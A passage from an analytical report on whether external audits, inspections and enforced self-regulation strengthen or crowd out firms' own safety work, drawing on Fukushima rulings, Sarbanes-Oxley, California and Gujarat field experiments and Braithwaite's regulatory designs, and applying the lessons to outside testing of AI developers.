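Courts have continued to hold TEPCO liable. On 2 September 2026 the Osaka District Court ordered it to pay some of 221 evacuees about ¥90 million, roughly 3% of what the group had asked for. The court rejected their claim against the state, finding that regulation could hardly have prevented the accident (张, *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*, 2026). On 16 October the Sendai High Court ordered TEPCO to pay in another case (Caixin, *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手*, 2026). These awards are consistent with the acquittals, because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator compensate victims whether or not it was at fault.

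The courts' view that regulation would not have helped is largely compatible with TEPCO's admission that it might have avoided the worst, because the two concern different precautions. The Tokyo High Court considered a sea wall, which a bigger wave than expected would have overtopped. TEPCO was referring to dry batteries and spare power, which help after water has come in.

The judges in the criminal case had to decide whether three individuals could have predicted the flood clearly enough to deserve punishment, not whether TEPCO had been prudent. A sensible company takes precautions against many things that its managers could not be convicted for failing to predict. The acquittals are good evidence against the claim that executives knew the wave was coming, but much weaker evidence on whether the company should have treated the accepted method as sufficient.

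### The Onagawa plant

Another company, Tohoku Electric, ran the Onagawa nuclear plant further up the coast. Onagawa was closer to the epicentre than Fukushima Daiichi and had the same regulator, but its reactors shut down safely. The safety researchers Airi Ryu and Najmedin Meshkati compared the two plants in 2014. Tohoku Electric had built Onagawa higher above the sea than Fukushima Daiichi because people inside the company had insisted on it.

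The comparison shows that the rules allowed a company to do more than TEPCO did. The regulator approved both plants, so approval alone cannot have made managers stop at the minimum. Banks under the same supervisors differed in a similar way before 2008.

Comparing the two companies can't establish that Tohoku Electric's attitude to safety made the difference. The coast around Onagawa had a long history of large tsunamis, while TEPCO had no record of a large one starting off Fukushima. Managers with TEPCO's habits might also have built high at Onagawa because of that history. Tohoku Electric also made its choice before construction, when adding height meant changing a plan. By 2008 TEPCO would have had to explain why it was changing a plant it had been running for decades, and nobody knows how Tohoku Electric would have behaved in that position.

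Ryu and Meshkati also knew which plant had survived when they made their comparison. Someone who picked a different survivor could have reached a different conclusion. TEPCO ran a second plant a short way down the coast, Fukushima Daini, with the same management and the same regulator. The tsunami hit Daini too, and its staff brought all its reactors to a safe shutdown without releasing radioactive material.

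## Sarbanes-Oxley: managers must certify what auditors also test

TEPCO's executives defended themselves partly by saying they had believed the company's safety officials were dealing with the danger. The head of an American listed company would find it harder to make this defence about its accounts. In 2002, after the accounting fraud at Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires chief executives to personally certify their companies' figures and the controls behind them. It also requires outside auditors to test those controls. Regulators then had to stop managers from counting the auditor's test as their own.

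Internal controls over financial reporting are the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts. For example, a company may require two people to approve each large payment, or regularly count its stock and compare the result with its records. The law has required listed companies to keep such controls since 1977, but before Sarbanes-Oxley most didn't have to tell investors whether the controls worked.

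### What managers and auditors each have to sign

| Section of the Act | Who acts | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 302 | Chief executive and finance chief | Certify every quarterly and annual report, and take responsibility for the controls |
| 404(a) | Management | Assess the controls once a year and publish the conclusion |
| 404(b) | Outside auditor | Report on the controls as well |
| 906 | Chief executive and finance chief | Certify the reports again, under threat of prison |

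Section 302, as set out in the U.S. Code, requires the two officers to state that they have reviewed the report, that as far as they know it contains no important falsehood, and that they have evaluated the controls within the previous 90 days. They must also have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any serious weakness in the controls, and about any fraud by managers or by staff with a significant role in the controls. Because managers must report these problems to the auditor, they need to have looked for them first.

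Under section 906, an officer who knowingly signs a false certificate faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and one who does so "willfully" faces up to 20 years and $5 million, according to FindLaw's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports*. But an officer who doesn't know the certificate is false does not commit this crime, so some may feel safer not asking. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive tried under the Act, blamed a huge fraud on subordinates who he said had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

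Congress made ignorance less useful to officers in two ways. They must certify that they have designed the controls so that important information reaches them. If misconduct forces the company to correct its accounts, they must also repay any bonuses they received, and any profit they made from selling its shares, during the year after it first published the false figures. The law's text doesn't limit this to their own misconduct.

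### The bar on using the auditor's work

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American listed companies, wrote the rules that put section 404 into effect. In its final rule (Federal Register, 2003), it accepted that managers and auditors would have to coordinate their testing, but warned that management "cannot delegate its responsibility to assess" the controls to the auditor. An auditor may help to document the controls if managers take an active part. But managers can't have the auditor do their testing and then accept responsibility for it, because the auditor would no longer count as independent. The law firm Perkins Coie explained to its clients that the auditor may also recommend better controls but may not design them.

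The SEC also required managers to state whether their company's controls are effective, name the framework they used to judge them and keep the evidence. They may not simply report that nothing has come to their attention to suggest a problem, which is easiest to say when nobody has checked. Asking staff whether a control works is generally not enough, so somebody has to test it. Managers can't call the controls effective if they find even one material weakness, meaning a fault that leaves a reasonable possibility of a significant error getting into the accounts and not being caught in time.

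The Act also created a regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB's current standard for these audits, *AS 2201* (2007), requires the auditor to obtain a signed statement from management that it did not base its own assessment even partly on the auditor's procedures. If managers refuse to sign, the auditor should withdraw or decline to give an opinion.

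Managers have another reason not to leave errors for the auditor to find. When an auditor finds a significant error that the company's own controls would have missed, the auditor must treat it as a sign of a material weakness in those controls. The company can still correct the accounts before publishing them, but investors may read that its controls were inadequate, and the executives have to explain why. This rule raises F, the loss from being caught in the earlier model of a firm's choice, for errors the company would otherwise have left to its auditor.

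Some recent AI rules have similar provisions, and an equivalent rule for AI developers might have changed how Anthropic used METR's work. Anthropic would have had to declare that it had judged its model's research abilities without relying on METR's tests. Anthropic's miscount of its staff survey, which METR found, would have counted as evidence of a weak internal process as well as a mistake to correct.

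The auditor, on the other hand, may use work done by the company's internal auditors and other staff. The PCAOB allows more of this when those people are competent and objective, and less when the control carries a high risk. A company with a good internal audit team may therefore pay less for its outside audit, which rewards it for doing its own work well.

### Copying the auditor's method

Managers who couldn't use the auditor's results could still copy the auditor's method. In the first years, auditors had a detailed standard to follow, while managers had very little guidance. In a 2006 consultation, the SEC acknowledged reports that managers' assessments were "driven largely by" the auditors' standard. Ben Bernanke warned about this kind of imitation in bank stress tests. The evidence that it happened is better for Sarbanes-Oxley, though it consists of what companies and others told the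 SEC.

Auditors' standards were a poor guide for managers, who already know how their business works and don't have to prove it to an outsider. SEC officials had seen this problem by 2005, when the *Staff Statement on Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* urged each company to use its own experience and judgment and to stay focused on producing reliable accounts. In 2007 the SEC issued separate guidance for managers, and the PCAOB replaced its first standard with a shorter one.

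The PCAOB tries to limit imitation by telling auditors to vary their tests from year to year, so that companies can't predict them. It also limits how much comfort managers can take from a good result. Auditors don't have to look for faults less serious than a material weakness, and they aren't allowed to report that they found none, because readers might conclude that none exist.

The 2007 changes also settled an argument about what the auditor should judge. The IIA, the professional body for internal auditors, had complained that companies were paying for three opinions on the same controls. Managers gave one, and auditors gave one on the managers' assessment and another on the controls themselves. The IIA wanted to drop the auditor's opinion on the controls, but regulators dropped the one on the managers' assessment instead.

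That was probably better for investors, who want to know whether the controls work. But it did less to keep managers careful, because an auditor who tests only the controls may never learn that managers barely looked at them. The Fed's review of banks' planning, by contrast, examined the managers' own work. The IIA had an interest in the matter, since its members do much of the testing behind managers' assessments, but its point is still valid.

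### Small companies with no auditor to follow

Small companies show what managers do when they must assess their controls but no auditor tests them afterwards. Larger companies began filing both managers' assessments and auditors' reports on controls in 2004. Companies with a public float (the value of shares held by outside investors) below $75 million began filing managers' assessments three years later and never had to file the auditor's report. Congress made this exemption permanent in 2010 and in 2012 extended it to newly listed "emerging growth" companies for up to five years. Both exemptions appear in the current text of section 404 in the U.S. Code. The SEC's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020), published in the Federal Register, extended the exemption to somewhat larger companies with revenue under $100 million.

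In *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, Ge, Koester and McVay (2017) estimated the exemption's savings and costs between 2007 and 2014. They calculated the savings by comparing how fast audit fees had risen since 2003 at exempt and non-exempt companies, according to freewritings.law (2018). The costs came from companies that failed to disclose weak controls.

| Effect of the exemption, 2007–2014 | Estimate |
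|---|---|
| Audit fees saved | $388 million |
| Lower operating performance because companies left weak controls unrepaired | $719 million |
| Fall in market value that came late because investors didn't know | $935 million |

The sum of the last two figures overstates the loss, because the shares would have fallen anyway and people who sold them before the bad news gained roughly what the buyers lost. But the lost performance alone is nearly twice the saving in fees. These estimates are uncertain because researchers have to infer the weaknesses that companies didn't disclose.

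Managers without an auditor might report fewer weaknesses because they searched less, because they searched just as hard but missed what an auditor would have caught, or because they found weaknesses and kept quiet. The poor performance is some evidence that silence isn't the whole explanation, since managers who knew a weakness was costing money could have fixed it without telling anyone. But it doesn't show whether managers who missed weaknesses had searched less or just as hard.

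These results don't rule out crowding out either. An auditor could make managers a little less careful and still find more than enough problems to make up for it, as in one version of the earlier model. But the results do suggest that managers didn't take over the work when the auditor was removed. That gives some reason to doubt that AI developers would test more carefully if outside testers left.

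Peter Iliev studied companies close to the size threshold in the law's first years in *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010). Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously. Compliance was also expensive, as the CLS Blue Sky Blog notes in citing his study, and on balance it reduced the market value of small companies.

Companies just above and below a threshold differ little in other respects, so comparing them is usually a good way to isolate a rule's effect. Iliev's comparison of American companies around the $75 million threshold can't isolate what the auditor added, however, because companies below it were then exempt from both the managers' and the auditors' duties. The comparison is more useful for foreign companies listed in America, because those under $700 million could delay the auditor's report while managers still had to produce theirs.

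Iliev found that the law cost small companies more than it was worth, while Ge and colleagues found that exempting them cost more than it saved. Both may be right, because Iliev studied the expensive first years, when companies had to document their controls from scratch, and Ge and colleagues mostly studied the years after regulators had simplified the audit. Iliev also used share prices, which reflected what investors expected the law to do, whereas Ge and colleagues estimated what happened to companies whose weak controls went unreported.

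Congress also asked its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine the 2010 exemption. GAO's *Internal Controls* (2013) reported that exempt companies had generally had to correct their published accounts more often than other companies. This is weaker evidence, because small companies have fewer accountants and would probably make more mistakes whether or not an auditor tested their controls. GAO recommended that the SEC consider requiring companies to disclose whether an auditor had tested their controls, so that investors would at least know.

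### Who finds the faults, and who reports them

Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham (2011) studied audit firms' records on companies that have the auditor's test, and found that auditors had detected about three-quarters of the control faults still unfixed at the end of the year. Managers at all these companies were supposed to have assessed the controls themselves first. A manager can apparently obey the rule against using the auditor's work by doing a thin assessment and waiting for the auditor to find the faults.

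A more generous explanation is that the count understates what managers found, because it leaves out faults they found and fixed during the year. At a hypothetical company with 100 faults, managers find 60 and repair 50 of them before the year ends. The auditor then finds 30 of the faults that managers missed. The count would include only the 10 faults managers found but had not repaired and the 30 the auditor found. The auditor would be credited with three-quarters of the total, although managers had found twice as many faults. Researchers would need records of repairs during the year to know which explanation is closer to the truth.

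Having both managers and auditors check a company's controls didn't guarantee that investors were told about weaknesses. Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) examined companies that had to correct their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Managers and auditors had both signed reports on the controls, but only a minority of the companies had reported any weakness while the errors were happening, and that share fell over time.

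Rice and Weber's sample makes the system look worse than it is, because it excludes companies that reported a weakness and fixed it before it caused an error. But they also found that companies in need of outside money were less likely to report their weaknesses, which suggests that some managers knew of weaknesses and chose not to report them. In a later study with Biyu Wu, they found that after a company corrected its accounts, lawsuits and dismissals of managers were more likely if it had reported a weakness beforehand than if it had not. A manager who noticed this would learn to search less for weaknesses, or at least to record fewer of them.

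AI developers could face the same difficulty. If a company lists the faults in its safety work, as Anthropic did after its test break-ins, journalists and lawyers can quote the list. A company that reports nothing may escape attention until something goes wrong.

### Whether internal audit shrinks when external audit grows

Other researchers have asked directly whether internal and outside audits replace each other, mostly by looking at what companies pay their outside auditors. William Felix, Audrey Gramling and Mario Maletta (2001) surveyed large American companies and their auditors, and found that the outside audit fee was lower when internal auditors contributed more to that audit. Internal auditors therefore seem to substitute for outside ones in at least some of the work.

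Jenny Goodwin-Stewart and Pamela Kent (2006) found the reverse among Australian listed companies, where those that used internal audit more also tended to pay higher external audit fees. David Hay, Robert Knechel and Helen Ling (2008) found the same pattern in New Zealand. These results suggest that companies that care about control spend more on both internal and external auditing.

The studies disagree less than they appear to. Felix and colleagues measured how much internal auditors helped with the outside audit, while the other two studies mainly measured how much internal audit a company had. A careful company could have a large internal team and a thorough outside audit, and still save on audit fees by having the two teams share work.

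Fees are also a bad measure here because they record what the company pays the outside auditor and don't directly show how hard its own people are working. A company that buys a troubled foreign business may need more internal and external auditing, and the two will then rise together even if neither affects the other. Fees also depend on bargaining, so a lower fee may mean less work or just a better deal.

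By law, the same firm must audit a company's accounts and its controls in one engagement, and GAO found that companies don't report separately what they pay for the controls audit. Companies also find it hard to isolate their own costs of testing controls, because the software they use often has other uses.

The substitution in the American study also runs in the less worrying direction, since the external auditor does less because the company's internal auditors have done more. To detect crowding out, researchers would need to count internal audit hours before and after a change in the external audit that the company did not choose. A company crossing the size threshold for section 404(b) would come close to providing such a test, though companies can often anticipate crossing it.

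### Signatures lower down, and the cost

A chief executive can't personally check every control, so the SEC's 2003 rule lets other staff do the testing under management's supervision. Many companies went further and set up chains of sub-certifications, in which each manager signs a statement for the one above and the chief executive signs last. Critics complain that certification has become paperwork for junior employees, who can hardly refuse to sign, and that top executives now rely on those signatures.

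The defence is that a warehouse manager knows better than the chief executive whether anyone counted the stock, and may count it more carefully if required to sign for it. Both things presumably happen. A signature adds responsibility only if the signer can refuse and will be listened to, a power HBOS's risk staff lacked. The same applies when an AI developer asks its safety researchers to sign off a release.

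Companies complained more about the cost. The SEC at first expected the managers' part to cost about $1.24 billion a year, or $91,000 per company, according to GAO's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003). Section 404 ended up costing far more than expected. In the SEC's *Responses to ACSPC Request for Public Input* (2005), one person commenting on small companies predicted that new companies would avoid the stock market.

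In *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?*, Gates and Leuschner (2007) reviewed the early studies and gave qualified support to the view that the Act had hurt small firms, at least at first. In *Was Dodd‐Frank justified in granting internal control audit exemption to small firms?*, Mithu Dey and Sullivan (2012) showed that small companies paid proportionately more for the controls audit even after the 2007 changes, but noted that this doesn't prove the audit cost more than it was worth. The estimates by Ge and colleagues suggest that the audit would have been worth the money for exempt companies as a group.

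The high costs are also a sign that companies did a lot of extra work on their controls even though an auditor was checking them too. That is evidence against a simple form of crowding out. But much of the work may have gone into documents that an auditor could inspect, as Michael Power would have predicted.

### The SEC's proposal of May 2026

On 19 May 2026 the SEC proposed to exempt most listed companies from the auditor's test of controls. The test would apply only to companies with a public float of at least $2 billion that have been filing reports for at least five years, according to Mondaq's *SEC’s Filer Status Proposal*. About 81% of companies would be exempt, including those that already are, but they account for 6.5% of the total float. Managers would still have to assess their controls and certify their accounts.

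Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, argued that the changes would make being a public company more attractive (National Law Review, *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*, 2026). George Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, objected that companies would go without the auditor's test by default, whereas Congress had meant the relief for new companies to be temporary. Georgiev (2026) also doubted that the SEC has the legal power to exempt so many companies. The SEC could adopt the rule as early as the first half of 2027, according to Mondaq's *Simplifying The Public Company Framework*.

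If it does, researchers will get a much better test than Iliev had. At about the same time, many companies worth between $75 million and $2 billion would no longer be required to have the auditor's test but would keep all their own duties. Researchers could see whether those companies cut their internal audit staff and whether their managers kept finding weaknesses at the same rate. Some companies will probably keep paying for the auditor's test, and they may well be the more careful ones, so the comparison should include every company allowed to stop.

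## Randomised inspections and audits in California and Gujarat

Most of the Sarbanes-Oxley evidence compares companies that differed in other ways besides whether an auditor tested their controls. In California and in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, firms were chosen at random to get an outside check, or a better one.

### California's random inspections

Ordinary inspections don't reliably show whether inspection works. Inspectors often visit after an accident or a complaint, so the places they visit have more injuries than others, which can make inspections look harmful. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, so inspections can look more effective than they are.

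Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 workplaces that Cal/OSHA had not picked. Each was the only site of a firm with at least ten employees. The researchers matched each inspected firm with the one closest in size among firms in the same industry and region that had gone two years without an inspection.

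The California study counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of firms' own injury logs. Inspectors often make firms keep fuller logs, so a workplace can seem more dangerous after a visit than before it.

Annual injuries fell by 9.4% at inspected firms compared with the others, and the cost of claims fell by 26%. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms and 5.6% of the others had gone out of business, a difference that could easily be chance. The best estimate for employment was a rise of 2.7%, and the data were consistent with anything from a 0.5% fall to a 5.8% rise, which rules out large job losses. The estimate for sales was much less certain, and a fall of 8% would fit the data.

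Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress under the same title, compared the study to a clinical trial. The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence only "moderate". Cal/OSHA had picked the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it picked from, so they had to choose the comparison firms themselves. Cal/OSHA may have picked some of those firms too but never visited them. The reviewers still had some confidence in the result because injuries in the two groups had been similar, and had followed similar trends, before the inspections.

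The same researchers later studied a lottery run by the federal regulator, OSHA, and this time they knew which workplaces in the draw had been chosen and which had not. The lottery covered 13,251 especially hazardous workplaces, according to *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* by Arnold Ventures, a foundation that supported the study. It reports that serious injuries fell by about 4% at the chosen workplaces that OSHA visited, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. This probably understates the effect, because OSHA also visited about a quarter of the workplaces it had not chosen. The published version of the study, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a 9% fall over five years.

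### What the fall in injuries says about managers

Injuries fell after inspections, which is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim that inspection makes managers neglect safety. If managers had left safety to the inspector, injuries should have risen.

The Robens committee, however, blamed the whole system of rules and inspectors, and every firm in the California study was subject to such a system, whether or not it was inspected. Levine acknowledges that his method can't measure how the threat of inspection affects firms that inspectors don't visit. The threat could make those firms more careful or, if the Robens committee was right, less careful.

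The study also doesn't show how the inspected firms became safer. Levine suggests that they may have fixed a fault the inspector found, learned something from the inspector or become more aware of danger. A new guard on a saw can prevent injuries for five years even if nobody in the firm does anything more about safety, so the lasting improvement doesn't prove that managers were working harder on safety. A fall in injuries from hazards the inspector hadn't mentioned would be better evidence that they were.

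Workers' compensation cost these firms about $25,000 a year on average, so a 26% cut saved the firm or its insurer about $6,500 a year. If the fixes were cheap, managers had been passing up savings, perhaps because they hadn't noticed the hazards. In the earlier model of a firm's choice, an inspector who points out hazards makes the firm's own search easier, which can raise its effort even without any threat.

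Other research comes a little closer to measuring effort. Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections on occupational health*, reviewed 37 publications from Europe and North America. In several, firms introduced more safety measures after an inspection, although in two studies the uninspected firms improved too. Inspections also had more effect when followed by an advice session for managers. But most of the studies had no random assignment, and some relied on reports from one person at each firm.

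### Auditors chosen and paid by the plant

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Formal safeguards limited an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors whose reports were inaccurate.

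In practice, nobody trusted the audits. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants paid about 24,000 on average, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were useless and reviewed them only as a formality.

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat and changed those plants' audits for two years. The researchers assigned auditors to these plants by lottery and paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements. In the second year, the researchers paid more to auditors whose readings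 were closest to the colleges'.

The repeat measurements, or back-checks, showed how inaccurate audits were under the old system. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre for fine dust from boiler chimneys, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

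| Dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old system | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants that weren't paying them, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

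About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution. The auditors had no power to clean up a plant, so the plants must have reduced the pollution themselves. They released as much waste water as before, but it was cleaner, which suggests they hadn't simply cut production. This is more direct evidence of a firm's own effort than the California study provides.

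But the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The improvement came from roughly the dirtiest fifth of readings, probably because plants slightly over the limit were unlikely to be punished even if their pollution was reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in under 10% of cases where its inspectors found pollution less than one and a half times the limit, and in more than 70% of cases where they found pollution above ten times the limit.

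This fits the earlier model. Pollution mostly harms other people, so L, the firm's own loss from an escape, was close to zero for these plants. An honest auditor made the plants more likely to be caught, but that mattered only where F, the loss from being caught, was large.

The average partly reflects a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the highest readings, the estimated fall shrank by a third or nearly a half, depending on the cap. They also tested their changes as a package, so they can't say how much random assignment would achieve without the back-checks or the higher pay. Most importantly, every plant in the experiment was subject to audits. The results therefore show that honest audits made plants clean up more than corrupt ones did, but they don't show what the plants would have done without audits.

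### Twice as many inspections, little more compliance

During the same years, the researchers and the regulator also doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants, assigning the extra visits at random. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that these plants complied only slightly better.

In an earlier version of the study, Duflo and colleagues reported that the regulator was more than twice as likely to cite a plant for breaking pollution rules if the plant received extra inspections. But it was no more likely to find plants emitting more than five times the limit, which were the ones it punished severely.

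The researchers think the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator's staff chose which plants to visit, they inspected half of them less than once a year, but could inspect those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a statistical model of the regulator's choices, Duflo and colleagues estimated that the visits its staff chose led to three times as much cleaning up as the same number of random visits would have. Even so, the staff knew little about how much each plant polluted, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

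Random inspections worked better in California, possibly because injuries cost employers money. An inspector there could show a manager how to prevent an injury that the firm or its insurer would otherwise pay for. A plant in Gujarat saved money by polluting, so telling its managers about the pollution gave them no reason to stop unless a penalty followed. The comparison plants in Gujarat were also still getting ordinary inspections, so the two experiments had different starting points. Better targeting might have helped in America too, where Johnson and colleagues estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces differently.

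### How far this carries over to AI

An AI developer resembles the Californian employers when an outside tester finds a flaw that would embarrass the company or drive away customers. The company has its own reasons to fix such a flaw, so telling the developer may be enough. When a flaw would mostly harm strangers, the developer is more like the Gujarati plants and needs to face consequences for what the tester finds.

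At present, bad test results often have few consequences for an AI developer. Gujarat's regulator had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the audited plants in the year before the experiment, whereas AISI disclaims responsibility for release decisions. A bad report, if published, could still hurt a developer's reputation more than a textile mill's.

Safety would also be harder to measure well in AI. The federal figures imply about five serious injuries a year at each workplace, enough to see whether safety was improving. With no AI catastrophes to count, researchers would have to use proxies such as break-ins during tests or vulnerabilities in a monitoring system, which may be a poor guide to rarer and worse dangers.

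The back-checks worked because a second laboratory could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet, with the same equipment, and compare it with a legal limit. Some AI testing could work this way, with a second evaluator repeating a random sample of the first one's tests on the same version of the model. But if the two disagreed about how much a model would help someone build a weapon, the disagreement would probably come from differences in their methods, and it would be hard to call either report false. Most of the dangers that AI tests assess also have no agreed limit.

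Gujarat's regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants and had to guess which were dirtiest. An AI institute has so few developers to test that it doesn't face this problem, but it still has to decide what to examine. If it doubled its tests for dangers that developers already handle well, it might produce many more reports but change very little, as the extra inspections did in Gujarat.

Developers can also refuse outside testing. Even in Gujarat, where the law required audits, about 30% of plants filed no report in a given year. The researchers suspected that these included especially dirty plants, so they also measured pollution at plants that had not filed. A similar study of AI would need figures from developers that refuse testing, and few of them would volunteer any.

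Even with 13,251 workplaces in the federal study, a 4% fall in injuries was barely distinguishable from chance. A similar experiment on the few frontier developers could therefore detect only a very large effect. Researchers could instead randomly choose which dangers an outsider tests at each company, and compare the company's own work on those dangers with its work on the rest.

A developer might move its staff from the untested dangers to the tested ones. Firms seem to do something similar with workplace safety. Schubert and colleagues describe a study in which companies that had broken safety rules in one American state later committed fewer violations there but more in other states. Researchers would need to measure the developer's total safety work, or they could mistake a shift in effort for an increase.

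## Regulation that makes firms write and defend their own safety plans

The auditors in Gujarat compared each plant's pollution with limits set by the state. Some regulators instead make firms write their own safety rules or plans, then hold the firms to them. The aim is to keep outside pressure on firms without letting managers think of safety as the inspector's job.

### Company rules with the force of law

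Drug company executives told John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, roughly what the Robens committee had suspected. One in Australia said that if the company fudged a research result, it was the Health Department's job to find out. One in America said that when colleagues disagreed about a drug's safety, they sometimes avoided deciding by leaving it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses drugs there. Managers rarely describe this attitude so openly, but Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, chose these remarks from a research programme covering more than 200 senior executives at fifty multinational companies, so they don't show how common it was.

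He concluded from the same research that companies could inspect themselves better than governments could. At one Australian drug factory, a government inspector came for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. The American parent company sent three inspectors twice a year, without warning, for more than a week. One quality manager slipped weak samples in among the normal ones to see whether laboratory staff would report them, a test that government inspectors had no legal power to run. But companies often lacked the will to act on their inspectors' findings when it would cost them money.

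Braithwaite's design, enforced self-regulation, is meant to make companies willing to regulate themselves. The government orders each company to write safety rules that fit its own business. The regulator takes public comments, then approves the rules or sends them back if they are too weak. Breaking an approved rule is against the law. The company sets up an independent compliance group to enforce the rules. Government inspectors still make some visits, but their main job is to check that the compliance group is independent and tough.

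The compliance group's routine reports stay private so that its staff can write frankly. But if managers overrule the group, its director must tell the regulator, so managers can keep matters private only by following the group's advice. A director who fails to report being overruled commits a crime.

Frontier developers' safety frameworks resemble the first step of this design, because the companies wrote their own rules. The next step is a regulator's approval, which Anthropic didn't need when it dropped its pledge to pause.

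Parts of the design already existed in 1982. American coal companies wrote their own plans for supporting mine roofs, and the government approved them. After a roof fall killed a miner at the Vanhoose Coal Company, a court sentenced a mine official to 60 days in prison for not following the approved plan. Officials could approve most plans with a couple of days' work, but an unusual one might take 30 days. Approving unusual cases quickly can be dangerous. Airlines also wrote the procedures for each new route, and Braithwaite partly blamed a lack of special scrutiny for the Air New Zealand crash in Antarctica that killed 257 people.

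People who read Braithwaite's drafts worried most that a compliance group could never be independent of the company that paid it. He answered that he had seen tough groups win arguments in drug companies. He suggested that senior compliance staff should control the group's budgets and promotions, so that its members didn't depend on the managers they checked. He admitted that managers could still refuse travel requests or hand out bad offices. He had no satisfactory answer to the objection that companies would write loopholes into their rules, except that they find loopholes in every system.

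### Sanctions that rise step by step

A regulator that can only close a company down may have little power over it, because everybody knows it will rarely do so. In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) proposed a pyramid of sanctions, with the mildest at the base because the regulator would use them most. The regulator starts with persuasion, then sends a warning letter, fines the company, prosecutes it, suspends its licence and finally revokes it. If the company starts to co-operate, the regulator eases off.

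Rising sanctions also discourage delay. A company that can negotiate over how and when to comply saves money in the meantime and may win concessions, but delay stops being profitable once each refusal brings a larger penalty. In the earlier model of a firm's choice, F would then depend partly on how quickly the company fixed the flaw.

Governments can treat a whole industry the same way. They can start by letting companies regulate themselves, move to enforced self-regulation if companies abuse that freedom, and impose detailed state rules if that fails too.

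The evidence for this was only suggestive. A study of 96 Australian regulators found one group that had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or stopping oil production, but almost never used them, perhaps because the threat was enough. But the study couldn't measure whether these agencies achieved their goals, and a regulator that has grown too friendly with its industry would also leave its powers unused. Partly to prevent such closeness, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted unions and consumer groups to comment on companies' rules and, where possible, join the inspections.

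They had better evidence about how inspectors help a company's own safety staff. Braithwaite often saw a coal mine's safety director or a nursing home's head of nursing take an inspector aside, point out a danger, and explain that head office thought the repair too expensive but would pay if the inspector insisted. One administrator said of inspectors, "Without them we'd have no power with the proprietor." This is crowding in, and it is stronger evidence than Bunn's analogy with outgunned guards that an outside check can help safety staff win arguments.

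Regulators can also discourage companies from looking for problems. In 1979 the drug company SmithKline found contaminants in two of its nasal sprays, praised the employee who had discovered them and recalled 1.2 million bottles. According to SmithKline executives, the FDA then issued a press release that made it seem the agency had found the problem and forced the recall.

### Regulating a company's planning, or its whole system

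Management-based regulation requires less of both companies and regulators. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) uses the term for laws that require a company to study its hazards and plan how to control them, without prescribing specific equipment or results. The regulator doesn't have to approve the plan, and some of these laws don't require the company to carry it out.

American meat companies, for example, must list what could contaminate food at each stage of processing and choose the points where they can prevent contamination. They set a limit at each point and decide what to do when a reading exceeds it. The Department of Agriculture doesn't approve these plans in advance, but it can later find that a plan breaks its rules. Coglianese and Lazer think this kind of law works best where companies differ greatly and results are hard to monitor, as they are in AI.

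A badly designed law could make a company prefer not to know about its hazards. Suppose a study of its processes would cost a company $50,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a change that would earn it $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 on average, so the company goes ahead. Now suppose the regulator can force the company to make any change that would benefit the public, and there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal such a change that would cost the company $2 million. The study's average value falls to minus $100,000, so the company doesn't do it.

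This example closely follows one from Coglianese and Lazer, who conclude that a regulator that enforces plans must also require planning and be able to see how the company planned. Otherwise the company may skip the study or hide what it found.

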